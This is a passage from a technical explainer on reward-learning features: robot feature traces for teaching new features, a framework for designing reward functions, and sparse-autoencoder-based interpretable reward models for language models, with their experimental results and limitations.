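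Another experiment used the method on an arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and, in the robot's model, a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm still passed closer to it after ten questions with the standard method than with the new one. When they had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods did about equally well, even one that asked random questions. The available paths varied widely in blade direction, so almost any question provided some evidence about it.

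### Teaching a robot a new feature

Asking about doubtful features helps only if the important ones are on the list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets people add features to the list. When a person pushes the robot, the program estimates β. If β is above a threshold, the program updates its weights as usual; otherwise, the robot asks the person to teach it a feature.

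The person teaches the feature with feature traces. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the robot's arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guide it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions. They don't have to assign numbers to positions, which people do unreliably.

A small neural network then learns a value φ(s) for each state from the order of the states along each trace. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model with φ in place of the reward, so states earlier on a trace tend to get higher values.

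Every pair of states on a trace provides a comparison, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the robot experiments, provides 741. The program also treats the starting points of different traces as tied with each other, and the end points likewise. Ten such traces therefore give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties.

The program adds the new feature to the linear reward with a weight of zero. It then uses the push that it couldn't explain to update that weight, and plans a new path. In Haug and colleagues' terms, the lesson is meant to lower the teaching risk, but the robot can request the lesson without access to the true weights.

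The person's traces also set the feature's zero point and unit, because its value is meant to run from about 1 at the start of a trace to about 0 at the end. If one person stops 60 centimetres from the laptop and another stops at 30, the first person's feature may fall half as fast, so the same weight penalises each centimetre half as much. The order of the states also doesn't determine the feature's shape, so a feature that drops sharply near the laptop and one that falls evenly can produce the same order but lead to different trade-offs in a weighted sum. For harder features, people can rate the two ends of a trace from 0 to 10.

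Someone familiar with the method taught a real robot arm six features, and the researchers tested the learned features on 10,000 states, many far from the traces. With ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the true ones. The hardest feature, which penalised hitting either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them, had only roughly the right shape. Spurious correlations between positions and orientations made it hard to train the network on both together, so the researchers gave it one or the other. A designer therefore still had to decide which kind of raw input mattered for each feature.

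They then compared this approach with learning the whole reward from demonstrations, using a network that received the raw state and the known features. In each of three tasks, the true reward depended equally on one known feature and one unknown feature. The reward with a taught feature was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, and it led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points. The network trained on demonstrations didn't improve consistently with more of them, up to the maximum of ten, though it might have caught up with many more.

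Twelve people new to the method taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks, and these errors did not differ significantly from those of an expert's features. Rewards built on them were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, all 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In a real home, someone who has just pushed the robot away would have to work out what bothered them, which might be something as vague as comfort.

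In the 2022 extension by Bobu and colleagues, the learner started with no features. People taught it each feature separately, then gave demonstrations to show how the features should combine. This usually worked better than learning from raw states, but the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation. Teaching features separately helps because demonstrations alone would have to show both what matters and how much. Traces also cover states that a good demonstration avoids, such as holding coffee directly above a laptop.

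### From objectives to features

A designer can also try to make a better list of features before collecting any data. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published in August 2026, describes three steps. The designer first lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, which the designer can measure as the trip's duration in seconds. Passenger discomfort is harder to measure, so the designer might use passengers' satisfaction ratings.

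The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, and gives each variable a cost. A variable is covered if the designer has selected it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The designer needs to cover every variable that matters at the lowest total cost. This is equivalent to cutting every path from an original cause to a variable that matters, which a standard network-flow algorithm does efficiently.

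But covering a variable in this sense doesn't guarantee that a linear reward can express it. Suppose only a trip's length and the robot's speed affect how long the trip takes, and both are cheap to record. The procedure could then drop minutes from the list:

| Length in metres | Speed in metres a minute | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 120 | 30 | 4 |

Any weighted sum of length and speed gives the first two trips the same total as the last two, because both pairs have the same total length and the same total speed. But the first pair takes 4 minutes in total and the second takes 5, so no weights on length and speed can reproduce a simple penalty on minutes, even though length and speed determine the minutes exactly. The designer would have to add length divided by speed as a feature.

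The third step is the search for weights described earlier, in which each question roughly halves the remaining set. With n features, the number of questions grows as n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the allowed error. One stated advantage of the framework is that the answers can never contradict each other. This is also a weakness when the person answering makes mistakes, because one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights without causing a contradiction that would expose the error. If each answer is right 95% of the time, the chance that 20 answers are all right is 36%.

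The evidence for the framework is proofs and bounds on running time. It includes no experiments with people, so it is still unknown whether asking "why?" leads designers to better lists.

### Features taken from a trained network

A language-model reward model usually ends in a weighted sum, w·h, which makes it a linear reward model whose features h come from a trained network. The earlier questions about linear rewards therefore apply to it too. Training only the last layer restricts the learned reward to the span of h, while training the whole network also changes the span. The individual weights are hard to interpret because different weights can produce the same rewards when the features also differ, as happened when mixing minutes and metres changed the courier's weights but not its rewards.

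A sparse autoencoder looks for a more readable set of features. It is a small network that rewrites a list of numbers x as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, then tries to reconstruct x from z. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, compute z by keeping only the K largest entries and use it for a linear reward:

z = TopK(W(x − b)), r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

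They first trained the autoencoder on the numbers that a language model's middle layer produced from about a billion tokens of ordinary text. They then froze the autoencoder, discarded the language model's later layers, and trained its earlier layers and the weights w on about 80,000 comparisons. In their largest model, z has 65,536 entries, at most 192 of which are non-zero for any response.

To name the features, they collected passages that activated each one and asked GPT-4o what those passages had in common. A feature described as calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080, and one described as harmful actions and advice had a weight of −0.00088. The signs make sense, but the designer can learn little from the sizes without also knowing how strongly each feature usually activates.

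The names can be misleading too. The feature described as ethical considerations had a weight of +0.00071, but one of the passages that activated it was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," a stock closing line with no ethical content. A designer who trusted the name might think the model rewards ethical reasoning when it partly rewards a polite ending, which is the kind of spurious cue described in the previous section.

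The dataset also has barely more than one comparison per weight. Many features rarely activate in the comparisons, so the data provide little information about their weights, however clear the features' names are. Training the earlier layers after the autoencoder has been frozen can change what activates a feature, although the researchers named the features only after this training.

Editing a weight has a predictable effect on the score, because changing wᵢ by δ changes a response's reward by δzᵢ, which is zero if the response doesn't activate feature i. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety questions and hardly changed for other responses, including the rejected responses to the same questions. This is good evidence that the feature activates selectively, but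 it doesn't show how a language model trained on the edited reward would behave. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting a reward model for one cue can strengthen another cue in the language model trained with it.

The readable features didn't make the reward model less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, it scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model from the group that published the preference data. Replacing the autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the pretrained features seem to help. Two versions built on a smaller language model scored 62.5 and 64.2.

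*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder to reduce the amount of training. It selects 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal numbers, and SparseRM measures how far a response extends along each direction. A small network turns the 256 measurements into a score, so the reward is not strictly linear in them. SparseRM has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the other methods tested. Its two safety versions each learned from 1,000 labelled examples.

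The researchers also varied what the small network received:

| Input | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the internal numbers | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The autoencoder's own activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Random directions gave accuracy within three percentage points of the selected ones. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on meaningful features, so a high score is weak evidence that the selected features capture what people care about.

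The selected directions may still generalise better. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter the data for training a language model. The selected directions gave slightly better results than all the internal numbers, scoring 79.9% against 78.7% on safety, 60.4% against 59.5% on red-teaming and 65.2% against 64.9% on truthfulness. Liu and colleagues found that the original comparisons and the text that the language model generates were more similar along the selected directions, which they suggest explains the better results. But the gaps are small, and each figure comes from the best of five rounds of training, which can make chance differences look like real improvements.

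### Choosing between chosen and learned features

A feature takes less data to learn when people supply more of its meaning directly. With a good list of features, five or ten questions improved the weights noticeably. Teaching one new feature took about ten traces. The reward models needed thousands of labelled responses or more, plus the text used to train their autoencoders. These tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but designers clearly save a lot of data when they can describe a feature in a formula.

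A formula can also generalise in ways that a network has to learn from data. A formula for distance to a laptop works wherever the laptop is. Bobu and colleagues collected 40 traces instead of the usual 20 to teach a learned version of this feature that had to work at a new laptop position. But nobody has a formula for something like harmful advice, and a learned feature with an approximate name may be the best available.

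A longer list of learned features leaves fewer objectives outside the span but also makes a missing feature harder to notice. The nurse's ten trips along route B lowered β because no weighting of the two penalties fit them. With 65,536 features, some weighting will fit almost any ten choices, so β can stay high even if none of the features is related to doors.
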